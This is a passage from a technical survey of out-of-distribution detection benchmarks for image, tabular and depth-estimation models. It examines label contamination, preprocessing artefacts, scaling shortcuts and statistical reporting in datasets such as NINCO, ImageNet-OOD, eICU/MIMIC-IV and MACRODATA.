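| OpenImage-O (far) | 89.2 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 93.4 |

Detectors come close to solving Textures and iNaturalist for the full ImageNet, and they do almost as well on CIFAR-10's far sets. SSB-hard is nowhere near solved. The far sets for CIFAR-100 are also still difficult, and softmax confidence does worse there on handwritten digits than on Tiny ImageNet, so a far set is not always easy to detect.

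A detector with a high AUROC can still wrongly reject many ID images. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, the reverse of the definition used so far. At that threshold, the best detector rejects 14% of ImageNet images when iNaturalist is the OOD set, while every detector rejects at least 73% when SSB-hard is.

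No detector scores best on every dataset. ViM, which detects feature components that are unusual in the training data, scores 98.0 on Textures but only 65.5 on SSB-hard, where plain softmax confidence scores 72.1. A paper that tested ViM only on Textures would have reported a large advance.

Higher scores than these are possible, because the networks in the tables are all ResNets, a design from 2015. Replacing the ImageNet ResNet with a RegNet, another convolutional design, raised one older detector's average AUROC over the five OOD sets from 84.0 to 92.8. Switching to any other detector on the ResNet raised that score by less. Training also matters. The best near-OOD average in the 2026 results for the full ImageNet is 79.0, but Zhang and colleagues had already reached 82.2 with an older detector on a ResNet trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training picture.

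### A check on simple pixel statistics

Authors can check in a few minutes how much of the difference between two datasets lies in their pixel statistics. This check extends Tack and colleagues' total-variation test from one statistic to several.

1. Take equal numbers of ID test images and OOD images, after all resizing and conversion.
2. Describe each image by about ten numbers, such as the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, the total variation, the compressed file size, and the share of pixels with equal red, green and blue values.
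3. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, on half of the images to tell the two sets apart.
4. Compute its AUROC on the other half, and publish it beside the detector's score.

An AUROC near 0.5 means these numbers carry little information that a simple classifier can use. If the AUROC is 0.95, a detector's score of 0.95 is not evidence that it recognises anything about the objects.

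Like the supervised probes in the leak test, this classifier learns from labelled OOD images, so a high result shows that a shortcut exists but not that the detector used it. Total variation, as Tack and colleagues used it, needs only the training images and gives a fairer comparison. Compressed file size could also serve as a comparison. Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN, which becomes 0.917 if the order is reversed, and Serrà and colleagues found that file size gives almost the same ranking. So a rule that flags small files should score roughly 0.9 on one of the field's most popular dataset pairs.

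A high result can also come from the content of the images, because content affects the pixels. Snow scenes are bright, and images of digits are simpler than images of dogs. To find out whether content or processing is responsible, authors can put the original photographs from both sets through identical resizing and compression, then repeat the check. If the AUROC falls sharply, the difference came from the processing, and they can publish the reprocessed set in place of the old one.

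## How many images in an OOD set belong to the training classes?

An OOD set is contaminated when it contains objects from the training classes. Contamination usually makes the set look too hard, because recognising those objects counts as an error by the detector, whereas leftover traces of processing make a set too easy. Researchers tend to choose OOD sets by comparing class names, but two datasets with no class names in common can still contain photographs of the same things.

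### How different names hide the same objects

Categorical contamination occurs when an OOD category is, or includes, a training class. For example, the Places set has a category called "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class called "hay". Incidental contamination occurs when a picture from a category outside the training classes contains a training-class object, such as an aeroplane in a picture filed under "sky". Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" category of Textures includes zebras.

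Comparing names can catch only categorical contamination, and not all of it. ImageNet takes its class names from the WordNet hierarchy, so software can remove every subtype and supertype of a training class. But the hierarchy doesn't capture every overlap. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its pictures show German shepherds, an ImageNet class. Other names are unrelated in meaning but label the same kind of picture. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, nearly all images labelled "aqualung" show a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a training class.

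### The 2023 inspection

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined 400 random images from each OOD set commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background, and excluded images they could not decide on.

| OOD set | Contents | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
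| Species | Living things, from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the thousand in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes near the thousand in WordNet | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | Filtered ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 OpenSet | Classes dropped from an earlier ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
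| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that people judged to be OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between Places and OpenImage-O. Removing four patterns that match ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", only lowers the contamination rate for Textures to 20.0%, so most of the contaminated images come from the other patterns.

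The strict definition raises these rates. If a photograph shows a large bat with some oranges behind it, a user might reasonably want the system to flag the bat, even though "orange" is a training class. This picture is a poor test under either definition, because accepting it and rejecting it are both reasonable.

About four in ten images in SSB-hard show a training class, so detectors struggle with that set partly because those images are mislabeled as out-of-distribution.

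### Correct answers that count as errors

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the bat picture as a real example. A vision transformer, a stronger type of network, recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect an OOD image. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

The effect on FPR95 is easy to calculate. Let c be the contaminated share of the OOD set, a the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts, and f the share of true OOD images that it accepts. The measured score is

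FPR95 = c·a + (1 − c)·f

Suppose 200 of 1,000 images in an OOD set contain a training-class object. One detector rejects all 800 true OOD images and accepts 95% of the other 200, the same rate as for ordinary ID images. It accepts 190 images, so its FPR95 is 19%. A second detector misses the training-class object in half of the 200 images and wrongly accepts 5% of the true OOD images. It accepts 100 + 40 = 140 images, so it gets a better FPR95, 14%, despite doing worse on both groups.

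For Species, the same calculation gives the ideal detector an FPR95 of 0.95 × 57.0%, or 54%. Real detectors can score lower by rejecting training-class objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier. The best FPR95 was 40.2% on Species and 15.1% on a cleaned sample of it. Putting both figures into the formula gives *a* ≈ 59%. This estimate is rough, because a different detector was best in each case, but it suggests that contaminated images are harder to recognise than ordinary ID ones. The object may be small, half hidden or an unusual variety.

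Contamination also distorts comparisons between methods. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the FPR95 of softmax confidence fell by 25.6 points and that of a Mahalanobis detector by 33.2. On Places, they fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis detector's measured advantage was therefore about seven points too small on the uncleaned sets.

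### How NINCO was cleaned

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set requires checking the images by hand. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from the Species dataset, and the rest from collections of food, scenes and household objects or from new web searches.

They first checked each candidate class against the definitions of the ImageNet classes and rejected any that fitted even one synonym in a training label. They rejected Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet label includes the word "orangutan", although the label's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. They then inspected every image, with a vision transformer's five most likely classes displayed as a reminder. They deleted any image with a partly visible training-class object, any doubtful case, and any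 picture without the OOD object, such as a photograph of animal tracks. A training-class object that both the inspectors and the transformer missed could still be in the set.

Some classes were hard to detect even with clean labels. The best combination tested, a pretrained vision transformer with a Mahalanobis detector, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes. But it accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they mistake for bagels. A transformer trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the seals as fur seals, so they can be identified.

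Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the score for every class, because an average depends on which classes the dataset's makers chose. They also released the 2,715 images that remained after they inspected the older sets.

### ImageNet-OOD and the cost of avoiding doubt

Most of NINCO's images come from outside ImageNet, so a detector could still pick up differences in how the two datasets were collected. *ImageNet-OOD* reduces this risk by drawing its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, from ImageNet-21K.

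Its makers began by removing the thousand training classes and all their WordNet subtypes and supertypes. They also removed every living organism, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and, for example, doesn't list "herbivore" as a supertype of "cattle". A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, which makes it unclear whether a cat is OOD. The makers therefore widened each training class as far as they could without reaching a category it shares with another training class, and excluded everything inside the widened class.

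This left 5,074 candidates, too many to compare with all 1,000 training classes. The makers kept those that share a direct parent with a training class, as "coffee maker" does with "microwave", and compared example images for 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and six hours on a final check for mislabelled images. If one person viewed every image in that check, they spent about 0.7 seconds on each, enough to spot a wrong main subject but perhaps not a small object in the background.

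The newer detectors lost much of their advantage over softmax confidence on ImageNet-OOD. Averaged over 13 networks, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 84.6 on OpenImage-O and 79.8 on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B, which prunes and rescales the network's features, scored 90.1 on OpenImage-O and 79.5 on ImageNet-OOD. No detector beat softmax confidence by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Where the methods disagreed, ASH-B tended to flag images containing text, while ViM tended to flag images that look like textures.

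Excluding animals and plants made the labels more reliable but left out a large part of the problem. These results therefore provide little evidence about animals and plants, which are among the hardest cases in NINCO.

Another way to keep the source constant is to split ImageNet's thousand labels into ID and OOD groups. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with ImageNet-X. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, adds images that have the same labels but come from a different covariate distribution. A photograph can contain objects from both groups, so an image labelled OOD may still show an ID class.

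### Is CIFAR-100 out-of-distribution for CIFAR-10?

Charpentier and colleagues (2021) excluded CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet from their OOD data for CIFAR-10. They questioned how far the images of vehicles and animals in these sets are OOD, since they are similar to CIFAR-10's. OpenOOD uses both sets as near-OOD data for CIFAR-10.

Tiny ImageNet includes dog breeds, and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class, so a benchmark that uses Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set for CIFAR-10 has to remove those images first. Similarity to a training class is no reason to exclude an image. A wolf resembles a dog but belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, and a detector that accepts it as in-distribution has made the kind of mistake that near-OOD tests are meant to reveal.

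Some cases remain unclear even with careful labels. CIFAR-100 has a pickup truck class and CIFAR-10 has a truck class, and the two are hard to tell apart in images 32 pixels a side. The widening rule from ImageNet-OOD would also exclude more than exact matches. For example, CIFAR-10's only amphibian is the frog, so the rule would exclude newts as too doubtful.

Leaving out both sets also has a drawback. Charpentier and colleagues then had only house numbers and celebrity portraits, which share no classes with CIFAR-10 but differ from it in many superficial ways. A better solution is to keep the similar sets and check their images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did for ImageNet. They did not check the CIFAR pairs. Krumpl and colleagues list contamination among the faults of small datasets such as CIFAR, but do not say how common it is.

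### OOD images inside ImageNet

Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, takes its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set, which most benchmarks use as ID data. A separate project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the thousand classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined what those images showed.

Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the training classes that an image–text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original label. If the two disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. They accepted 655 images as OOD, found a training class in 962, and set aside 980 as ambiguous.

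The accepted images cover 522 different things. They include a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet, a tuba labelled "French horn" and a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

The table shows the lowest FPR95 among the same 21 detectors on each set, for EVA02-L and for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes.

| OOD set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned images from the older sets | 51.6% | 12.2% |
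| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

The difference is too large to come from sampling error, since the standard error of the 65.0% figure is about 1.9 points with 655 images. Which set is harder depends on the measure, though. EVA02-L's best AUROC is 84.2 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 83.3 on the full, contaminated ImageNet-1K-OOD, so the older set is slightly harder by AUROC.

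### Where does the difficulty come from?

Cleaner labels should make a set easier, and Rozumnyi and colleagues found this when they compared the 11 older sets with the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned. The best FPR95 was lower on every cleaned sample, and its average fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On SSB-hard, the best FPR95 fell from 33.1% to 24.0%, so contamination accounts for only part of that set's difficulty.

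Ambiguous images are a more plausible cause, but the annotators excluded the ones they recognised as ambiguous. A further experiment suggests that most of the rest are identifiable. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave image–text models two lists of names, the thousand training classes and a list of things outside them. The OOD score was the share of an image's total similarity that went to the training names:

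score = S_ID / (S_ID + S_outside)

S_ID and S_outside are the image's summed similarities to the names on each list. When the outside list held the 522 correct names, the best model's FPR95 was 6.0%. Like the supervised probes in the leak test, this result shows that the information is present, but the method is not a usable detector because it needs the correct names in advance. When the outside list instead held look-alikes that GPT-5.4 generated for each training class, the same model's FPR95 was 51.3%.

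Close resemblance to the training classes explains some of the difficulty. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 images as fine-grained, meaning that the object is a near relative of the class in the original label. When eight image–text models used only the names of the training classes, their average FPR95 was 83.1% on these images and 75.6% on the others. Even the others were harder than NINCO, where the average was 60.9%.

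The selection method is the most likely explanation for the remainder. Human checkers had already accepted every image in the set as an example of some ImageNet class, so the set consists of pictures that misled people. Images selected because they mislead a network stay difficult for less time. ImageNet-O contains images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, but EVA02-L detects most of them, as the table shows.

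ImageNet's training images went through a similar labelling process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and the same rate would give roughly 17,000 such images among the 1.28 million or so in the training set. A network trained on skies labelled "wool" learns to classify sky as wool, and a detector that compares a new sky with the training data is right to score it as in-distribution. In that sense the 655 images come from the training distribution and are OOD only by their corrected labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not test this. One could do so by searching the training set for near matches to the 655 images that carry the same wrong label, then retraining without them and checking whether FPR95 falls.

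### Does controlling the camera solve the problem?

For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues produced all the main images themselves instead of searching existing collections. They loaded objects into a prototype industrial sorting machine, one class at a time. A vibrating conveyor separated the objects and fed them onto a chute, and a camera photographed each one in free fall against a blue background. They inspected and cleaned the machine after every run, and no object appears in more than one image.

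Krumpl and colleagues bought most of the food in shops and got most of the grains and seeds from suppliers or plant breeders. Software and people then removed images of dust, badly lit objects and touching objects. Krumpl and colleagues also trained classifiers on parts of the data and used them to flag suspicious images in the rest for inspection.

Photographing single objects on a plain background almost eliminates incidental contamination, but it can still be unclear whether an object belongs to a training class. In the Food-grade task, the training classes are 324 undamaged foods, and the near-OOD classes include foods that Krumpl and colleagues deliberately damaged, for example by drilling holes in pasta. The damaged pasta is still pasta, but it counts as OOD because the task is to find food fit for sale. The purity of the classes also depends partly on the suppliers, since a stray grain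 of one wheat variety in a bag of another would be hard to see.

Krumpl and colleagues describe the dataset as free of contamination, but its "extreme-OOD" images come from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures, where they had no control over contamination. Some of those photographs could easily show one of the 324 foods. Such overlap has little effect on the best detector, GRAM, which uses correlations between features in a network's inner layers. Its average FPR95 on the extreme set was 0.00%, so it rejected practically every photograph, whatever it showed.

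On the images from the sorting machine, GRAM's average FPR95 was 35.7% for near-OOD classes and 19.8% for far-OOD classes. In the Almond task, it understandably accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts as in-distribution, but it also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. Each of those classes went through the machine separately, so mislabelled almonds can't account for the errors.

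## How are unrelated tables and patient groups used as OOD data?

Tables are harder to pair than image datasets because every column has a meaning and a unit. A model trained with kilograms of gravel in one column can't make a meaningful prediction when that column holds the angle of a robot's joint, and most tables don't have the same number of columns. Some researchers pair tables with the same number of columns even though the columns measure different things. Others look for two databases that record the same measurements, or divide one table by patient group, class or customer.

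### Concrete, buildings and a robot arm

In the 2021 paper, Charpentier and colleagues grouped three tables because each has eight input columns. Concrete has 1,030 rows describing concrete mixtures, and the task is to predict their strength. Kin8nm has 8,192 rows describing a robot arm with eight links, and Energy has 768 rows describing buildings. The researchers trained one set of models on Concrete and another on Kin8nm, and used the other two tables as OOD data each time.

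The table gives epistemic AUPR out of 100, with ID as the positive class. The chance and worst-possible scores assume that the test set contained 15% of the ID rows and all the foreign rows.

| | Concrete against Energy | Concrete against Kin8nm | Kin8nm against Energy | Kin8nm against Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.8 | 1.9 | 61.5 | 54.4 |
| Worst possible | 8.9 | 0.9 | 40.3 | 34.2 |
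| Dropout | 93.5 | 64.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Evidential Regression | 51.4 | 34.4 | 88.1 | 86.8 |
| Ensemble | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Scaling probably explains most of the perfect scores. Suppose the gravel column averages 970 kg per cubic metre in the training rows, with a standard deviation of 80. (These figures are illustrative.) A mixture with 1,050 kg becomes (1,050 − 970)/80 = 1. If the robot's angles lie between −1.6 and 1.6 radians, an angle of 0.5 in the same column becomes

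(0.5 − 970)/80 = −12.1

and so does every other angle, to one decimal place. A rule that flags any value more than ten standard deviations from the mean would score 100 without a network. In the other direction the gap is even larger. If the angles average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.9, a gravel value of 970 becomes about 1,078.

This assumes that the foreign rows were scaled with the training table's mean and standard deviation. Charpentier and colleagues say only that they rescaled all inputs to zero mean and unit variance. If they scaled each table by its own statistics, the foreign columns would have the same mean and variance as the training columns. A detector would then have to rely on differences in the shape of the columns' distributions or in the relations between columns, which is a harder and more informative test.

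When all the foreign rows lie far away in much the same direction, a detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Evidential Regression, trained on Kin8nm, scored 88.06 ± 11.94 on Energy and 86.84 ± 13.16 on Concrete. In each case the margin equals the shortfall from 100. If the margin is a standard error over five runs, this can happen only when four runs score exactly 100 and one fails. The failed runs must then have scored 40.3 and 34.2, the worst possible scores, which means the model ranked every foreign row as more familiar than every ordinary one.

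Its scores of 34 and 51 when trained on Concrete are well above chance, because so few of the rows in those test sets are ID. But the margins are about 20 points, which again suggests that some runs succeeded and others failed badly, so a user who trained the model once could get either result.

### Patients from another database

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023; journal version 2025) pairs two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. After filtering, eICU has 54,826 patients and MIMIC-IV has 18,180. The classifiers use the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. When one database serves as OOD data for the other, the benchmark avoids mismatched columns by using only the variables that both record, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose. It summarises each series of measurements with six statistics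 over seven time windows, giving 42 numbers per variable.

For near-OOD tests, Azizmalayeri and colleagues divided each database by a fixed patient characteristic. For example, they trained on patients over 70 and treated younger adults as OOD. The table gives AUROC out of 100 for three of the 24 detectors they tested. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each row, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the row is unfamiliar. The other two use a ResNet adapted to tabular data.

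| ID patients | OOD patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8 | 99.7 | 19.5 |
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5 | 96.9 | 63.6 |
| Cardiovascular unit (MIMIC-IV) | Other first care units | 79.4 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| Same-day surgery (MIMIC-IV) | Other admission types | 63.1 | 62.2 | 55.2 |
| Over 70 (MIMIC-IV) | Younger adults | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
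| Caucasian (eICU) | Other ethnicities | 55.1 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| Over 70 (eICU) | Younger adults | 50.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| Women (eICU) | Men | 51.0 | 50.4 | 53.7 |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is almost solved and that near-OOD detection remains open. The far-OOD scores call for some caution, because a detector may be responding to differences between the databases instead of differences between the patients. One of the six statistics is the number of observations in each window, which depends partly on how often staff or machines record a measurement. The benchmark also matches eICU's invasive blood-pressure readings with MIMIC-IV columns labelled only "blood pressure". A detector could use these differences in the same way that an image detector could use traces left by resizing.

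Softmax confidence scored 19.5 with MIMIC-IV as the ID data, so the network was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about those from MIMIC-IV. Replacing the ResNet with a transformer raised the score to 66.1, but in a two-dimensional example the transformer's confidence still grew with distance in some directions. The transformers were the best at predicting deaths in both databases, yet the Mahalanobis detector did better with the ResNet than with the transformers in both far-OOD tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues see this as evidence against Vaze and colleagues' 2021 claim that better classifiers make better detectors.

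The near-chance scores for age and sex suggest that the researchers removed the column that defines each split. Otherwise that column alone would have revealed the group, as the season column would have in the bicycle data. Without it, men and women in intensive care may have measurements too similar for any detector to separate. A supervised classifier trained to separate the two groups would show how much information remains, but the benchmark doesn't include one. It also doesn't report whether mortality predictions are worse for the held-out groups. If a model trained on women predicts deaths among men equally well, flagging every man would only withhold useful predictions from doctors.

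### Changing one measurement

The same benchmark creates artificial OOD patients by multiplying one feature of an ID patient by 10, 100 or 1,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this for 100 randomly chosen features and averaged the results. On eICU, the autoencoder's AUROC rose with the multiplier, from 80.5 to 88.4 and then 90.0. The AUROC of softmax confidence on the ResNet fell from 49.4 to 35.1 and then 16.8, because the network became more confident as the multiplier grew.

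Multiplying a feature does not change it when its value is zero, and a table of summary statistics may contain many zeros. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that multiplication guarantees a clear difference from the ID data, so a low score at a factor of 10 must reflect a failure of the detector. But if multiplication left 20% of the rows unchanged, even a perfect detector would score only 90, about what the autoencoder reached. Reporting the share of rows that changed would show whether zeros explain the low scores.

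Another problem is that the altered feature may be irrelevant to the prediction. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that standard tabular detectors, such as nearest-neighbour distance, ignore the target, so they cannot distinguish changes in columns the prediction depends on from changes in other columns. A wrong value in an unused column may be worth flagging as a data error, but the prediction could still be sound.

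### Letting a detector choose the OOD rows

Researchers can also split a table using a detector's scores. In *Representation Learning on Out of Distribution in Tabular Data*, Ginanjar, Li and colleagues (2025) applied one of two existing detectors to each of ten tables. They picked a threshold by hand in the tail of the scores and labelled the rows beyond it OOD. They wanted to test prediction on difficult rows, and the split does make prediction harder. On Adult, a table of census records, a simple classifier was 78% accurate on ordinary test rows and 27% accurate on the OOD rows.

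Such a split would be circular as a test of detectors, since the detector that made the labels would get a perfect score. The 27% accuracy also suggests that the detector picked out rows whose labels contradict the usual pattern, not rows that are simply unfamiliar. Unfamiliar rows should bring accuracy closer to guessing, but 27% is far below 50%. Adult has only two classes, so reversing every prediction would give 73%.

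### Thousands of outlier tests from classification tables

Anomaly detection is also called outlier detection, and the normal rows are called "inliers". Its standard benchmark for tables, ADBench, has 57 datasets. In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) criticise it for including near-duplicates and tables derived from images and text. They also argue that its outliers mostly resemble random noise added to every column. They infer this indirectly from three methods that do well on ADBench, all of which rely on nearest-neighbour distances or on outliers simulated with extra noise.

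Their replacement has 2,446 datasets in three parts. OddBench contains 790 tables with labelled faults, fraud and other real anomalies, SynBench contains 800 synthetic tables, and OvRBench contains 856 converted classification tables. OvRBench comes from a large collection of web tables and from existing classification benchmarks. For the web tables, the conversion works as follows:

1. Find a column named "label" or "target" with two to ten different values, the most common of which covers at least half of the rows.
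2. Treat the most common class as inliers and all the others as outliers.
3. Discard outliers at random until they make up a randomly chosen share between 5% and 20%.
4. Put half of the inliers in the training set, and the other half in the test set with all the outliers.

The last step raises the share of outliers in the test set. If 20 of 100 rows are outliers, the test set has 40 inliers and 20 outliers, a share of 33%. If only 5 are outliers, the share is 9.5%. The chance level of AUPR therefore varies more than threefold between tables, and Ding and colleagues compare methods by rank instead of averaging the raw scores.

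The first filter reduced the web collection from 627 million tables to about 11 million. It removed tables with fewer than 1,000 rows or fewer than three numerical columns, and dropped columns that only rise or fall, since these may be row numbers. For OddBench, Ding and colleagues took half of the remaining tables and searched them for words such as "fraud" and "failure". They removed duplicates and kept a table only if a random forest classifier trained with the outlier labels reached an AUROC of at least 0.60. They then inspected the 2,907 candidates by hand and found that only 1,300 were about anomalies. Removing more duplicates left 790.

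The random-forest check removes tables whose columns contain almost no information about the outliers, a problem the patient-group tests could not rule out. An unsupervised detector may still miss the outliers in the remaining tables. Ding and colleagues report that supervised methods did significantly better than unsupervised ones on these benchmarks, as Balachandran's probes did on images and text.

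### Does the best method stay the best?

Ding and colleagues ran 14 methods on all 2,446 datasets and ranked the methods on each dataset by AUPR. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods that it wins. Elo is a rating system originally used in chess.

| Method | Average rank | Win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | 69% | 1,355 |
| EGMM | 4.88 | 68% | 1,535 |
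| TabPFN-OD | 5.22 | 66% | 1,604 |
| Local outlier factor | 6.20 | 58% | 1,265 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 6.68 | 55% | 1,036 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 34% | 633 |
| NPT-AD | 11.44 | 19% | 55 |

OutFormer and TabPFN-OD are foundation models, trained in advance and applied to a new table without further fitting. EGMM is an older ensemble method, and NPT-AD is a neural network trained from scratch on each table. Nearest-neighbour distance ranked second in an earlier comparison on ADBench but seventh here.

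A large benchmark mainly reduces the role of luck. A method's rank varies between tables with a standard deviation of about 3.8. The standard error of its average rank would be about 0.5 over 57 tables, so a lead of half a place would mean little, but it is only about 0.08 over 2,446 tables. Paired tests on the AUPR scores found OutFormer significantly better than every other method. However, OutFormer ranks first by average rank but only third by Elo, and because ranks vary so much between tables, the best method on average may do poorly on a particular one.

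The comparison also favours methods that need no tuning. Ding and colleagues averaged the older methods over many settings, including poor ones, while the foundation models had no settings to choose. Averaging is reasonable when a user has no labelled outliers to tune on, but a well-chosen setting could narrow the gap. The benchmark paper and *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which introduced OutFormer, also share most of their authors, so results from other groups are especially useful.

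Wu and colleagues report that OutFormer had an average AUROC of 68.2 on the 14 tables of NEO-Tab, against 74.2 for nearest-neighbour distance. OutFormer also scored lower on random splits, at 74.8 against 78.6, so NEO-Tab's unusual test rows can't fully explain the gap. A more important factor may be that NEO-Tab's ID data contain several classes, while OvRBench's contain only one. ADBench also remains in use. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) tests a new foundation model on it, giving the model only ID rows as context and using its density estimate as the OOD score.

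### Is a new customer out-of-distribution?

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN takes a labelled table as its context. Wu and colleagues study what happens when a test row belongs to an entity, such as a person, seller, region or block of time, that is absent from the context. In their example, a marketplace sorts listings into product categories. A detector should accept a new seller's listing in a known category but flag a listing in an unknown one. They call this task open-entity OOD detection. In the medical benchmark, by contrast, a row is OOD because it belongs to a new patient group.

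The unknown class in each NEO-Tab table is the smallest class with at least 30 rows. Its test rows, like the ID test rows, come only from new entities or later periods. This restriction is necessary because, on six of the tables, 62% to 92% of the unknown-class rows belonged to entities in the training data. If those rows stayed in the test, a difference between ID and OOD scores could be due to the entity as well as the class.

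Wu and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why a new entity can look like an unknown class. Suppose the model starts with a prior probability π_y for each class y, to which it gives weight α. Each context row then adds a weight w_i to its own class, and the weight shrinks towards zero with distance from the test row:

p(y) = (α·π_y + total w_i of context rows in class y) / (α + total w_i of all context rows)

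Suppose there are two classes with equal priors, α = 1, and three context rows, all from class A. If each row has a weight of 0.9, the probability of A is (0.5 + 2.7)/3.7, or 86%. If the test row is far away and each weight is 0.01, the probability is 0.53/1.03, or 51%. The confidence falls whether the distant row comes from a new seller or a new category. A ReLU network's confidence can instead grow with distance.

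On a table of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar people, 0.51 for known classes from new people, and 0.76 for the unknown class. On that table, ranking by confidence gave an AUROC of 17.7, while ranking by a feature distance gave 86.7. But the formula doesn't explain every failure. On three other tables, confidence rose with distance from the context.

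Wu and colleagues calibrate their method, CCD, on held-out groups. It combines confidence with three distances. Its average AUROC of 81.8 was the highest of the 17 detectors, and the difference was statistically significant against 14 of the other 16. It was not significant against the next-best detector, which uses TabPFN without labels and scored 74.9. Wu and colleagues evaluated CCD on separate entities but used the same tables to design it, so its advantage may be smaller on new tables.

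CCD's scores also varied widely between tables. It came first on only four of the 14, and on its worst table it scored 48.8, slightly worse than guessing. The score depends heavily on which class is treated as unknown. When Wu and colleagues held out the second-smallest class in each table instead of the smallest, CCD's average fell from 81.8 to 68.9.

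## What counts as out of distribution in depth estimation?

A depth-estimation model takes a single photograph and predicts how far away the visible surface is at every pixel. Robots and self-driving cars can use these predictions to judge distances with an ordinary camera. A single photograph doesn't contain enough information to determine the distances, because a toy car near the camera can look exactly like a real car farther away. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) point out in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* that the model has to rely on prior knowledge of object shapes, sizes and scene layouts. It learns these from its training scenes, so its predictions may be wrong for other kinds of scenes.

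Depth estimation outputs a distance, so there are no classes to withhold. Researchers usually train on one dataset and use another kind of scene as OOD data. The two standard training sets are NYU Depth v2, which shows indoor rooms with distances up to 10 metres, and KITTI, which shows German streets filmed from a car, with distances up to 80 metres. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), early models trained on one of these failed on the other because the scenes differ in scale and the cameras differ in properties such as focal length. A detector can use the same differences, along with any traces of resizing, to tell the datasets apart.

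### From a map of uncertainties to one score

A depth model can give an uncertainty for every pixel, but a benchmark needs one OOD score per image. The usual solution is to average over the pixels, and the score then depends on which quantity is averaged. If the model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at each pixel, that quantity could be the variance, σ², or the entropy, which equals ln σ plus a constant. Here are two images of four pixels each.

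| | σ at the four pixels (metres) | Mean variance | Mean of ln σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.01 | −1.55 |
| Image B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.92 |

Image A is more uncertain when measured by variance, and image B is more uncertain when measured by entropy. A few very uncertain pixels dominate the variance but affect the entropy much less.

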